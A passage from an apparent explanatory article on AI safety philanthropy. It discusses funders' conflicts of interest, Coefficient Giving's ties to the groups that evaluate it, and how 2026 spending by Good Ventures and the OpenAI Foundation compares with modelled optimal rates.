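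A funder who owns AI shares loses money if the campaigns she pays for succeed in slowing AI down. Anthropic seems to take the same conflict of interest seriously among its staff. According to Fortune (2026), it asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero, and at least one admitted they would not be happy.

The conflict is sharper when employees of AI companies fund the groups that check those companies. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has said that its employees could become a major source of donations for organisations that might review its safety claims. Transformer reports that METR's ban on money from AI companies also covers their executives and anyone METR works with directly on major risk decisions, while Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Critics expect industry donors to neglect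 groups that want to stop the industry. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't prove this, since a funder can reject a proposal for ordinary reasons.

Coefficient Giving pays for much of the research and journalism that people use to judge its choices. It funds Redwood, Epoch AI and Transformer, which discloses this. Levin, who devised the leverage multipliers, is one of its grantmakers. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but their agreement with the foundation about timelines is weaker evidence than agreement from people with no ties to it would be.

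Investors might also bring AGI closer. Buying new shares gives an AI company money to spend on development, while buying from an existing shareholder may help the company only indirectly, by increasing demand and making it easier to raise money later. A small investor's effect is tiny, since $100 million is about 0.01% of Anthropic's June valuation, but the effect would be larger if much of the safety field invested this way. Grants can also bring AGI closer. One reader of the recruitment post thought the foundation's earlier grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

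### How actual spending compares with the models

The models express recommended spending as a share of capital, which is much harder to estimate for the field than its spending. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer's figures imply that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion in March, and the foundation said in a recruitment post that it expected roughly $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to go to AI in 2026. The table shows how the spending rate depends on whose money is counted. The last two rows use the bulletin's total of $1.8 billion for all private funders.

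| Capital available for AI safety | Spending in 2026 | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| All of Moskovitz's wealth ($10 billion) | $1 billion | 10% |
| Half of it ($5 billion) | $1 billion | 20% |
| That half and a tenth of the AI fortunes ($45 billion) | $1.8 billion | 4% |
| That half and half of the AI fortunes ($205 billion) | $1.8 billion | 0.9% |

In Cook's simulations with random inputs, the best spending rate was about 8% a year until 2030, while funders in 2022 were spending at most 3%. Good Ventures now seems to be spending at or above the 8% rate. Its true rate may be lower, because Coefficient Giving reports commitments, some of which cover several years, such as its three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI. The estimate of Moskovitz's wealth may also leave out money he has already given to his foundation.

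How fast the field as a whole should spend depends on how much of the new wealth its owners will give to AI safety, which they may not know themselves. If they will give a great deal later, Trammell's point about other funders suggests that Good Ventures has good reason to spend faster now than the field's ideal rate.

The holders of the new fortunes are giving much more slowly. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion a year, across all its causes, is about 0.5% of its assets. In either model, only Dickens's schedule for a funder who expects AGI in about a hundred years starts this slowly. The foundation is new and can't easily sell a large stake in OpenAI, so its first year may not reflect its plans. But it would have to give about ten times as much to reach the 5% that American private foundations must pay out each year, whatever they think about AGI.
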